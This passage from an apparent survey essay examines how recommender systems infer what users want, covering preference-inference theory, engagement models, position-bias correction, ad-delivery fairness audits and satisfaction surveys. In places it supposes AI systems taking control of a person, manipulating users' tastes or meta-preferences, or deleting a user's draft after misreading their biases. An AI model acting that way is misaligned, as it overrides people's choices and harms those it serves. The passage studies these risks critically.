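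He may also have no interest in either anger or sleep, and simply open whatever is at the top of the feed. All three explanations predict the same thirty clicks, but they differ in what they predict elsewhere:

| Explanation | A calm post is on top and the enraging one is second | At 4 p.m. someone offers to lock his feed from midnight |
|---|---|---|
| He wants enraging posts | Opens the enraging post | Refuses |
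| He wants sleep but gives in | Opens the enraging post | Accepts |
| He opens whatever is on top | Opens the calm post | Could do either |

A platform could run the first test by shuffling the feed. The second test assumes that the choice the man makes in advance is a better guide to his goals than what he does at midnight. Without that assumption, accepting the lock wouldn't show that he wants to sleep, because he might be too strict with himself in the afternoon and pursue what he really enjoys only at midnight.

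### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a pair. The reward function $R$ stands for the person's goals, and the planner $p$ stands for everything that turns goals into behaviour, including reasoning, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the goals gives the policy $\pi$, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation:

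$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the man's whole policy, including how he would respond to the offer of a lock, so further observation cannot help. The observer only has to split the policy into a reward function, which represents the man's goals, and a planner. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

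Many of the pairs that fit are absurd. Suppose the man accepts the lock whenever someone offers it, and opens the enraging post whenever there is no lock. These three pairs reproduce his behaviour exactly:

| Goals | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Every action scores 0 | Ignores the goals and produces his actual behaviour | He wants nothing |
| Whatever he does scores 1, anything else 0 | Takes the highest-scoring action | He wants everything he does and never makes a mistake |
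| Whatever he does scores −1, anything else 0 | Takes the lowest-scoring action | He hates everything he does and always chooses wrongly |

A sensible pair of goals and planner can be turned into an absurd pair that produces the same behaviour. Suppose a man wants sleep but plans badly at midnight. If we reverse the sign of his goals, and the planner reverses it again before acting, the two reversals cancel and he behaves as before. But in this second pair, his goal is to be exhausted.

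A feed designer who counts every click as something the user wanted has in effect adopted the pair in which the person never makes a mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

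A program that produces a fitting pair of planner and goals can also produce the behaviour, with one more instruction to apply the planner to the goals. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The absurd pairs are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be, because each needs only a program for the behaviour and a few short instructions, such as "score everything 0" or "take the highest score".

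A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it must specify how much of each action comes from preference and how much from bias. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and those digits then affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must specify the size of each such effect, which behaviour alone doesn't determine.

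Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for the man's behaviour has 1,000 lines. An absurd pair might take 1,005 lines, a sensible pair 1,200, and the sensible pair with its signs reversed 1,202. A preference for short programs would select an absurd pair. Even if we could exclude the absurd pairs, the program in which he wants exhaustion would be only two lines longer than the one in which he wants sleep.

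Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, provided the programming language can express basic operations briefly. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible pairs are more complex. The argument from reversed signs doesn't depend on that claim, and it shows that a learning system can't reliably use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others probably want and which mistakes they tend to make. The researchers call these normative assumptions, and show that observed behaviour alone can't supply them.

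Evidence about how someone reached a decision might help. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see which estimate she used. We would still have to be sure that a variable named "chance of winning" represented that chance, and a human brain doesn't have such labels.

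### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model each user of a feed as having an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. They make the strong normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. The names come from the psychology of automatic choice, but the model needs only a conflict between the two systems. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, so greed can't explain its failures. It can observe how long users stay, but not how happy they are.

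A user looks at one item after another. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$, which they call the span of the content. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average, minus $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability $p$, the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Once system 2 has had enough, each further item costs the user $W$ and brings no benefit. The expected benefit of a session, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are

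$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

System 2 can foresee the expected benefit, and if it is negative the user stays away. With $W = 1$, the formulas give these results:

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar{v}$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
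| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.85 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Three kinds of content in the table produce sessions of five items, but their benefits to the user are 1, 10 and 2.5. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits. Engagement is highest just before the user quits, when the user gains nothing.

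The main theorem shows that if the most engaging content available is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. A long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video is an example of the second case, and it can waste a user's time even if system 1 plays no part.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement serves users almost as well as possible if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Moreishness is not always harmful, either. If raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 3 to 4, the user's benefit would increase from 4 to 5.

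Surveys after each session could help a platform work out which kind of content it has. For the very moreish content in the table, a session of three items is worth 2.2 on average, but a session of ten items leaves the user 1.5 worse off. For content that stays interesting for longer and is not moreish, a session of ten items is worth 20. Satisfaction that rises with session length and then falls is therefore a sign of valuable but moreish content. Visits are another clue, because long sessions combined with fewer people choosing to visit suggest that users are wary of being drawn in.

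Kleinberg and colleagues don't fit their model to data from a real platform. They also assume that users know how much they will gain from a visit and that users' tastes don't change. People who underestimate the pull of a feed would keep visiting even when the expected benefit is negative, so a platform could push them well past the point where users in the model quit.

### Inferring mental states

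Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend this reasoning beyond feeds. They say a designer faces an inversion problem whenever the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's knowledge, that the behaviour data don't directly measure. They compare this to a submarine's sonar, which records only how long a sound takes to return. Physics explains how distance, temperature, pressure and salinity affect that time, so the crew can work backwards to the distance. The researchers argue that algorithms should similarly use psychology to infer the mental state that produced a behaviour.

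The argument applies to experts as well as users. A hospital that automates the reading of X-rays wants a radiologist's expertise, but the training data contain what radiologists said about particular images. In one experiment, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into an X-ray, and a large share of the radiologists didn't notice it. Training a program only to predict such readings doesn't reward it for catching what radiologists miss.

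Psychological theories usually predict the direction of an effect, but inversion also requires knowing its size. Suppose people's clicks favour their own group by 3 percentage points, and their comments, which take more thought, favour it by 1 point. With full deliberation, the bias might fall to zero or stay at 1 point. The designer can't tell which from the log, because it contains no fully deliberate choices, and so needs a mathematical model of how deliberation affects bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say they know of no formal technique that combines such models with machine learning to solve inversion problems.

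The comparison with sonar is also limited because engineers can test a sonar on an object at a known distance, but nobody can check an inferred preference against a direct measurement. Psychologists can show how a person's choices change with tiredness, hurry or the order of a list, but experiments alone can't establish which of those choices expresses what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that more data on behaviour won't establish this either.

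Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that inversion doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Their smart pantry would already be better if it ordered fruit and vegetables freely but treated the owner's appetite for crisps as ambiguous. This is a good reply when nearly everyone agrees what the mistake is, but it is less helpful when people disagree about which of someone's preferences is the real one.

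### Which preference should count?

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, the idea that we learn what people prefer from what they choose. Most recommender systems still work on this assumption. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that systems using people's ratings have widely fallen out of favour because they predict behaviour less well. Revealed preference also has a moral appeal, since it leaves people to judge for themselves how to live.

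One objection to inferring people's values from their choices is that people make mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann put it, failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that someone wanted to fail. A defender can reply that choosing means giving something up, whereas people can tell a survey they prefer documentaries without giving up anything. Anyone who corrects other people's choices also has to decide which ones were mistakes.

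Supporters of considered preference accept that burden. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, add better options to the usual conditions of information and self-control. They point out that many users complain about the heated tone of online debate but still engage with outrage. They also note that some values never appear in behaviour. For example, a person may want public debate to support democracy but cannot express that by clicking.

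Franklin and colleagues object that these conditions already favour one side of a person over another. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional, and there is evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A man might decide, every time he thinks it over calmly, not to ring his estranged brother, then ring him in tears one night and afterwards think it was the best thing he did all year. A system that learned only from his calm choices would wrongly infer that he preferred not to ring.

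Franklin and colleagues propose asking which of his preferences the man himself endorses. They call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes a guilty pleasure as something a person likes but would prefer not to like. Meta-preferences also help to judge changes in taste. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would welcome a recommender that changed his mind, which a rule against influencing users' tastes would forbid.

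But a recommender could also change people's meta-preferences so that they approve of everything else it changed. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this and say nobody knows how easy it would be, but they argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. The weight a meta-preference deserves depends on more than its stability, though. Someone who loves horror films may feel faintly that they ought to prefer opera, and Franklin and colleagues accept that such a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong preference.

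People may not even have stable preferences for a system to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. Franklin and colleagues add that behaviour creates preferences as well as expressing them. The man who opens whatever is on top of his feed may come to like enraging posts because he has read so many.

Some preferences don't change however a question is phrased, such as the pantry owner's wish for milk, so this doubt doesn't apply to everything. If it did, no one could say that a feed had ever served anyone badly. A designer could ask about the same thing in several ways and rely on the answer only when it stays the same. That would filter out preferences that depend on the wording, but not firmly held prejudices.

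### The charge of paternalism

Any system that sets aside what people do in favour of what they supposedly want can be accused of paternalism. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that people explore new things less than is good for them. To correct for this, they write, a recommender would have to override users' preferences and show them things they appear not to want.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more extreme possibility. If a machine aims to satisfy a person's goals and the person plans badly, the machine can often satisfy them better by taking control. For the man with the midnight habit, it could lock his phone without asking. It might even do better by changing what he wants, if the new goals were much easier to satisfy.

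One reply is libertarian paternalism, which holds that it is acceptable to guide people towards their own goals as long as nobody coerces them. A phone could offer the man a lock that he can undo. This removes the coercion, but the designer may still be wrong about the man's goals. Another reply is that every feed steers people, including one that shows the man enraging posts because he tends to open them. Leaving the feed alone is therefore not a neutral choice, though this doesn't justify any particular correction. The charge is stronger when a company inferred from a person's data that he needed the restriction than when he asked for it in advance.

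### Learning the bias together with the goal

Evans and colleagues tried to infer people's biases and goals at the same time, using a model of a person walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. They calculated how well many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error explained the person's route. The model also distinguishes naive walkers, who don't foresee that they will be tempted, from sophisticated ones, who take a longer route to avoid the temptation.

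In one example, the walker ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 0.59 probability that the walker prefers the café, because the routes suggest someone who sets out for the café and gives in on the way. That probability is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how likely the researchers think random errors are.

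They also showed such routes to 120 people, who gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But these people had already seen the walker choose the café twice, and the walker was only a drawing on a map. The experiment shows that people make assumptions similar to those built into the model, but it can't show that these assumptions are true of real diners.

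This approach works only if the researchers have included the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects to finish a paper in two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The cause is that people underestimate how long tasks take. A system that models only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

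A partial remedy is to let the strength of the bias vary. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (2022), a machine works with a simulated person without knowing how steeply that person discounts the future. At low settings, the discounting formula describes someone who sticks to plans, so the machine doesn't have to assume its partner is biased. But it can detect only the kind of bias the formula describes.

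Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that could represent many biases. To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This was not enough, because reversing the signs of both the goals and the planner would fit the behaviour just as well. They therefore tested two further assumptions separately. The first was that the person is close to rational, which they used as the network's starting point. The second was that the person's true goals are known in some tasks, so that the network could learn the biases from those tasks and use them to infer goals in others.

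Learning the planner could give better estimates of the goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Even with known goals in some tasks, a slightly wrong model with exact planning did better. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases. Better networks might change the balance between these losses and gains, but they would still need the assumptions.

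A known bias can even make goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person must decide whether to risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't infer their preference from the choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more.

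Shah and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents whose goals and biases they had programmed, so they could check its answers. To apply the method to a real feed, a platform would need some tasks in which it knew what users wanted, such as searching for a particular train time. It would also have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistake in those tasks as when they scroll through posts, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

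## Can the bias be corrected while still learning from behaviour?

A platform can remove a distortion without inferring a user's goals if it can measure the cause. Position on the page is the clearest case, because engineers can move an item and see how often people click it in each place.

### Dividing clicks by the chance of being seen

The standard correction for position bias is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a user saw the item, and the method divides each click by it. Suppose 1,000 people open a page on which 90% of them see the top item and 30% see a lower one:

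| | Users who see it | Clicks | Clicks ÷ chance of being seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top item | 900 | 225 | 250 |
| Lower item | 300 | 90 | 300 |
| Lower item, if some users avoid its author's group | 300 | 72 | 240 |

The top item gets more clicks, but only 25% of the people who see it click, compared with 30% for the lower item. The last column shows the estimated number of clicks each would get if everyone saw both, and the lower item comes first. In the earlier example of two songs, the same division would turn 70 and 60 downloads into 100 and 200, moving the better song to the top.

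In the last row, prejudice reduces the lower item's clicks from 90 to 72, so its corrected total falls to 240 and the top item again has the higher total. The correction adjusts for people who never saw the item, but it treats as uninterested those who saw it and skipped it because of its author.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used these weights to train search engines. Their procedure looks for the ranking function $S$ that minimises

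$$\hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{y\ \text{clicked}}\frac{\text{rank}(y \mid S(x_i))}{p_y}$$

Here $x_i$ is a search, $\text{rank}(y \mid S(x_i))$ is the position the new ranking gives a clicked result $y$, and $p_y$ is the chance that users look at the position where $y$ originally appeared. The penalty for ranking a clicked result low is larger if users were unlikely to look at its original position.

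Joachims and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if every relevant result had some chance of being seen and people click exactly the results they see and find relevant. They also prove that the method can still find the best ranking when people click by mistake, provided they click relevant results more often than irrelevant ones. But this second proof assumes one click rate for all relevant results and another for all irrelevant ones, and prejudice breaks that assumption by lowering the click rate only for some authors' results.

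To estimate the propensities, engineers swap the top result with a lower one for a small share of searches. If a result gets 100 clicks at the top and 33 when it appears fifth, people look at the fifth position about a third as often.

### Does the correction improve search results?

Joachims and colleagues tried the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. They mixed results from a model trained on corrected clicks and a model trained on raw clicks in one list, then counted which model's results people clicked more. The model trained on corrected clicks won 95 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102. This is good evidence that the correction helped the model find results people would click, but the test didn't measure whether those results were useful.

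In simulations, more data hardly improved the model trained on raw clicks, while the corrected model approached the performance of one trained on complete human ratings. With little data, however, the uncorrected model did better. The correction gives a click at a position that only 10% of people look at ten times the weight of a click at a position everybody sees, so a few stray clicks can dominate. Engineers can limit this by capping the weights. The simulations also suggest that weights can be too small and still help, but can do harm if they are too large.

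The right weight is hard to know. The simulations used a weight of 10 at the tenth position, but *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) used 2.51, based on how click rates declined down the page. Click rates alone are an ambiguous guide, since lower results get fewer clicks partly because they are worse.

In a larger test, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, trained models on about 1.8 million search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu and tested them on 6,985 searches for which experts had rated the results. Position bias was clearly present, since four ways of estimating it roughly agreed. The corrected models predicted clicks better, but they did not consistently rank results better by the experts' ratings.

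The models were scored on how well they placed highly rated results near the top. Inverse propensity weighting raised one model's score from 7.84 to 7.89 and lowered another's from 7.55 to 7.44. A random order scored 6.69. BM25, a formula that measures how well the words in a document match the search, scored 9.54, higher than any of the models trained on clicks.

Hager and colleagues suggest several reasons. The experts rated documents drawn from the top thousand candidates, but users could click only on the top ten. Experts may also judge relevance differently from someone in the middle of a search. If so, the corrected models may have learned what users wanted and still scored badly. The Baidu result shows that removing position bias won't necessarily make clicks agree with expert judgement, but it doesn't refute the method.

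*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva, 2025) corrects for position bias without estimating propensities. It predicts where each result would appear, then uses the difference between the predicted and actual positions to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. The paper reports better results than earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) adds that engineers can pick the wrong model if they compare candidates on raw clicks, so this method also removes the effect of position from the test clicks.

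### Why deleting the group label often fails

If a model favours one group, an engineer can delete the column that records group membership. This would have worked in the film experiments, because Agan and colleagues assigned the recommenders' names at random and no other input was related to the recommender's race. On a real platform, many inputs are related to group membership. Suppose a site has equal numbers of men and women, and women are twice as likely as men to follow each of five pages. If the five choices are otherwise unrelated, someone who follows all five has a 97% chance of being a woman (odds of 32 to 1), and a model can use that pattern without a column for gender.

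Facebook provided a real test after settling a housing discrimination lawsuit in 2019. Its Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list. For housing, credit and job ads, Facebook replaced this tool with Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, religious views, postcode and several other fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same deliberately skewed lists of 10,000 voters and ran the same ad to the resulting audiences.

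When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool and 91.2% of those who saw it through the new one. With a list of men, the shares of men were over 99% and over 95%. The results for age were similar. When the researchers used a list of Facebook employees, as an employer looking for similar recruits might, the new tool's audience was largely men aged 25 to 34.

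Sapiezynski and colleagues chose the skew themselves, so the experiment measures how much of it remains after the labels are deleted, not how skews arise. They also found that ad delivery can be skewed even when the chosen audience is balanced. When they ran two job ads to the same audience, balanced by age and gender, Facebook showed the ad for artificial intelligence jobs mostly to young men and the ad for supermarket jobs mostly to middle-aged women.

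### Forcing equal delivery

A platform can limit a model's outcomes instead of changing the information the model uses. Meta, Facebook's owner, had to do this for housing ads. A June 2022 settlement ended the use of Special Ad Audiences for these ads and led Meta to build the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The department also announced that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until June 27, 2026.

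The system compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Here $d_g$ is group $g$'s share of the ad's views. The target, $e_g$, is the group's share of all ad views in the past 30 days among people the advertiser wanted to reach. If the target is 50% men and 50% women but the ad's views are 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 0.1, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to meet the target. Meta reduces the variance by raising or lowering the advertiser's bids for different users. To measure the racial gap, it estimates people's race from their surnames and postcodes, so this remedy needs the kind of information that the earlier one deleted.

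Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of ads that were identical except that one was labelled as a housing ad, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's target, so they estimated it from the average result of the ads with the system on. Those ads would tend to look close to the estimated target even if the estimate were wrong. But the change in who saw the ads doesn't depend on this estimate. Black users accounted for 60–65% of the views of an ad for a hair product with the system off, and 43–44% with it on.

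At the same budget, ads with the system on reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups compared saw the ad less. Achieving equality by reducing everyone's access is called levelling down. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative based on splitting an ad's budget, and it reached more people in every group at lower cost, so some of the lost reach and added expense comes from Meta's design.

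The settlement's rules also leave gaps. They count views instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They require a racial variance of at most 10% for only 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. If Meta exempted the largest ads, the other 19% could account for about 79% of all views, according to a calculation based on political ads. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this. They did find that the system had a weaker effect on job and credit ads, which the settlement doesn't cover but for which Meta uses the system voluntarily. When they labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of the views.

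These losses are in reach and price. The operator of a feed that had to treat groups equally would more likely measure the loss in clicks, which can mislead. Suppose a rule replaces three posts by the user's own group, each with a 6% chance of a click, with three out-group posts at 5.5%. Per 1,000 users, the feed loses 15 clicks. But if users click on out-group posts one percentage point less often than they would on reflection, their reflective click rate for the new posts is 6.5%, and by that standard the change gains 15 clicks. If users have no such bias, the loss is real, but the click log would be the same in both cases.

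### Giving slow actions more weight

A platform could also give more weight to actions that take effort, such as writing a comment or saving an article, than to hovering and scrolling. This assumes that people think more before taking these actions, and that thinking more brings their choices closer to what they value.

The film experiments give some support. Models trained on unhurried choices favoured the participants' own group less than models trained on hurried ones, though they still favoured it. The audits of Facebook's News Feed and friend suggestions are consistent with this, but they can't isolate the effect of deliberation.

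Evidence from X suggests that designers shouldn't weight actions by effort alone. Replying takes more work than liking or reposting, yet Epstein and colleagues found that the posts people replied to matched their stated values less well than the posts they liked or reposted. Designers would do better to ask a sample of users for considered ratings and give more weight to actions that agree with those ratings, whether the actions are fast or slow.

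Actions that take more effort, such as commenting, are also rare. To have the usual 80% chance of telling a post with a 4% click rate from one with a 5% click rate, a platform needs to show each about 7,000 times. If comments are a hundred times rarer than clicks, detecting the same relative difference in comment rates takes about 700,000 views of each post. A model trained mainly on comments would therefore rely more on averages across similar posts, which can spread one group's bias to all users. The slowest signals, such as whether someone renews a subscription, are even harder to use, and Stray and colleagues report that current recommender designs don't handle long-term outcomes well.

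### Penalising changes in taste

A feed can change what people like even when it learns from better signals. A system that plans ahead to maximise engagement can do so by making a user's tastes easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating such changes before deployment and training the system to avoid them.

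The researchers first train a model to estimate a user's current preferences from what the user has seen and chosen, assuming a known rule for how preferences lead to choices. The model then simulates the user's future under a new feed, one choice at a time. The researchers compare the resulting preferences with the user's initial preferences and with those the user would have developed under a random feed. They call the shifts under a random feed "natural" and use them as a rough stand-in for what would happen without a recommender.

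To train the new feed, they add up how much its choices would appeal to the user under each of the three sets of preferences. The table shows the results for a feed that plans ahead, averaged over 1,000 simulated sequences of choices:

| Preferences used to score the feed's choices | Trained for engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
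| The user's preferences at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's preferences under a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, but the feed chose items that the users would also have liked before it influenced them. The larger sum is not independent evidence of success, because the feed was trained to increase that sum.

In a second, more informative comparison, Carroll and colleagues trained both kinds of feed using only the model's estimates of how users change, then tested them on the simulated users. The feed with the penalty scored 15.52 and the one without it scored 3.36, so the penalty still helped despite errors in the estimates.

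The researchers simulated all these users and designed them so that a feed could do better by manipulating them. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so steering people towards those tastes could improve the feed's results. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that modelling them might take far more data. An experiment like Gauthier and colleagues', which randomly assigned X users to different feeds, could test the first half of the method. Researchers could predict how each feed would change users' choices, then compare the predictions with the choices users made.

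That test wouldn't show which changes people object to. The penalty applies to any departure from the benchmarks, including one the user would welcome, such as learning to like mushrooms. The penalty also protects whatever prejudices people had at the start, since the feed gains by continuing to satisfy them.

### More varied raters and better records

Developers can also change who supplies the data. For gaze, this would probably make little difference to the average map, since Sirotkina found that different groups look at much the same places. It could make more difference for language models, because voters in one dataset often reject what voters in another prefer. Movva and colleagues showed that reversing votes can change a model's priorities. But they edited existing votes instead of recruiting new people, so their experiment doesn't show that a more varied group would have voted differently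 enough to matter.

Even if it did, a single shared model would still favour the majority. In the Community Alignment dataset, an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. If raters judged answers on format alone, the reward model would score lists 1.52 higher than paragraphs. A developer could cut the gap to 0.41 by recruiting until 40% of raters preferred paragraphs, but would still give everyone lists if they kept only the highest-scoring answer. Sampling from the answers instead would let some paragraphs through, though not necessarily to the people who want them. Separate models for separate audiences, like those Sirotkina proposes for gaze, could match answers to people, but would need enough data on each audience.

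Documenting who a dataset's raters were and what they had to do doesn't change the labels, so it can affect a model only if somebody uses the documentation to correct the data or the training. In the Baidu data, for example, Hager and colleagues found that about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content, and that the original experimenters had taken their position weights from a software library instead of estimating them from the data. Better documentation could have revealed both problems sooner. But when Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and estimated the weights properly, correcting for position still brought no consistent improvement in ranking.

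## Does it work better to ask people, or to let them decide?

A platform that removes the effect of position or group from clicks still uses clicks as the evidence of what people want. It could instead ask people about individual posts, rank posts by a written standard, or let users set the ranking themselves. All three replace users' habits with someone's judgement, so it matters whose judgement it is as well as whether the feed improves.

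### One answer per ten thousand videos

No platform can ask users about every post. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that viewers click on fewer than 2% of these questions. The company therefore gets at most one answer per 10,000 views.

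A platform ranks everything else by training a model to predict what each user would answer about each video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one way to do this. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converts each answer to yes or no. A small model learns to predict these answers, and its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of what the viewer will do. For example, if people often watch videos of car crashes to the end but then say the videos don't match their interests, the small model can learn to give less weight to a long predicted viewing time. Facebook then gives videos with high predicted scores a modest boost and moves those with low scores down.

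The predictions are rough. When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so it is still wrong about more than a third of its picks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a model this accurate would pick the post a user likes better from a random pair 56% of the time.

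Small improvements can still add up over millions of users. In a test with over 10 million people, Meta reports 5.4% more high survey ratings, 6.84% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement, but gives no margins of error. The better ratings are partly to be expected, because the feed was trained to raise them. Similarly, OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o measured user approval, which the model had been trained to increase. The rise in engagement is a separate result, but engagement is the measure the survey was supposed to correct.

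It is less clear whether surveys keep people coming back. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Short tests can also mislead. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. A group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality filters was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

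### What the question is for

The wording of a survey determines which goal the feed will pursue. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three questions on a large video platform, collecting between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. They then tested whether an answer helped to predict if the person would return the next day:

| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
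|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 78.0% |
| Plus how well it matched the viewer's interests | 78.2% |
| Plus how likely the viewer was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a clear difference, so the Meta researchers built it into the ranking. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a 95% interval from 0.004% to 0.056%.

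However, a person can expect to return without wanting to. The man who opens enraging posts every midnight could truthfully answer "very likely". A company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits is serving its own goal, and may bring back the habits the survey was meant to filter out. The company's goal does overlap with its users' goals. People's answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with their answers about whether videos were worth their time, and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6% in the test.

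Questions worded differently bring in different values. Participants in the workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post is good for the world than when asked whether they like it. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the users' answers gave popular backing to a judgement the company had already made.

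Who is asked also matters. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its midpoint, so people who swipe away at once never get to say why. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their questions whether or not people had skipped the video, and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of user who seldom respond.

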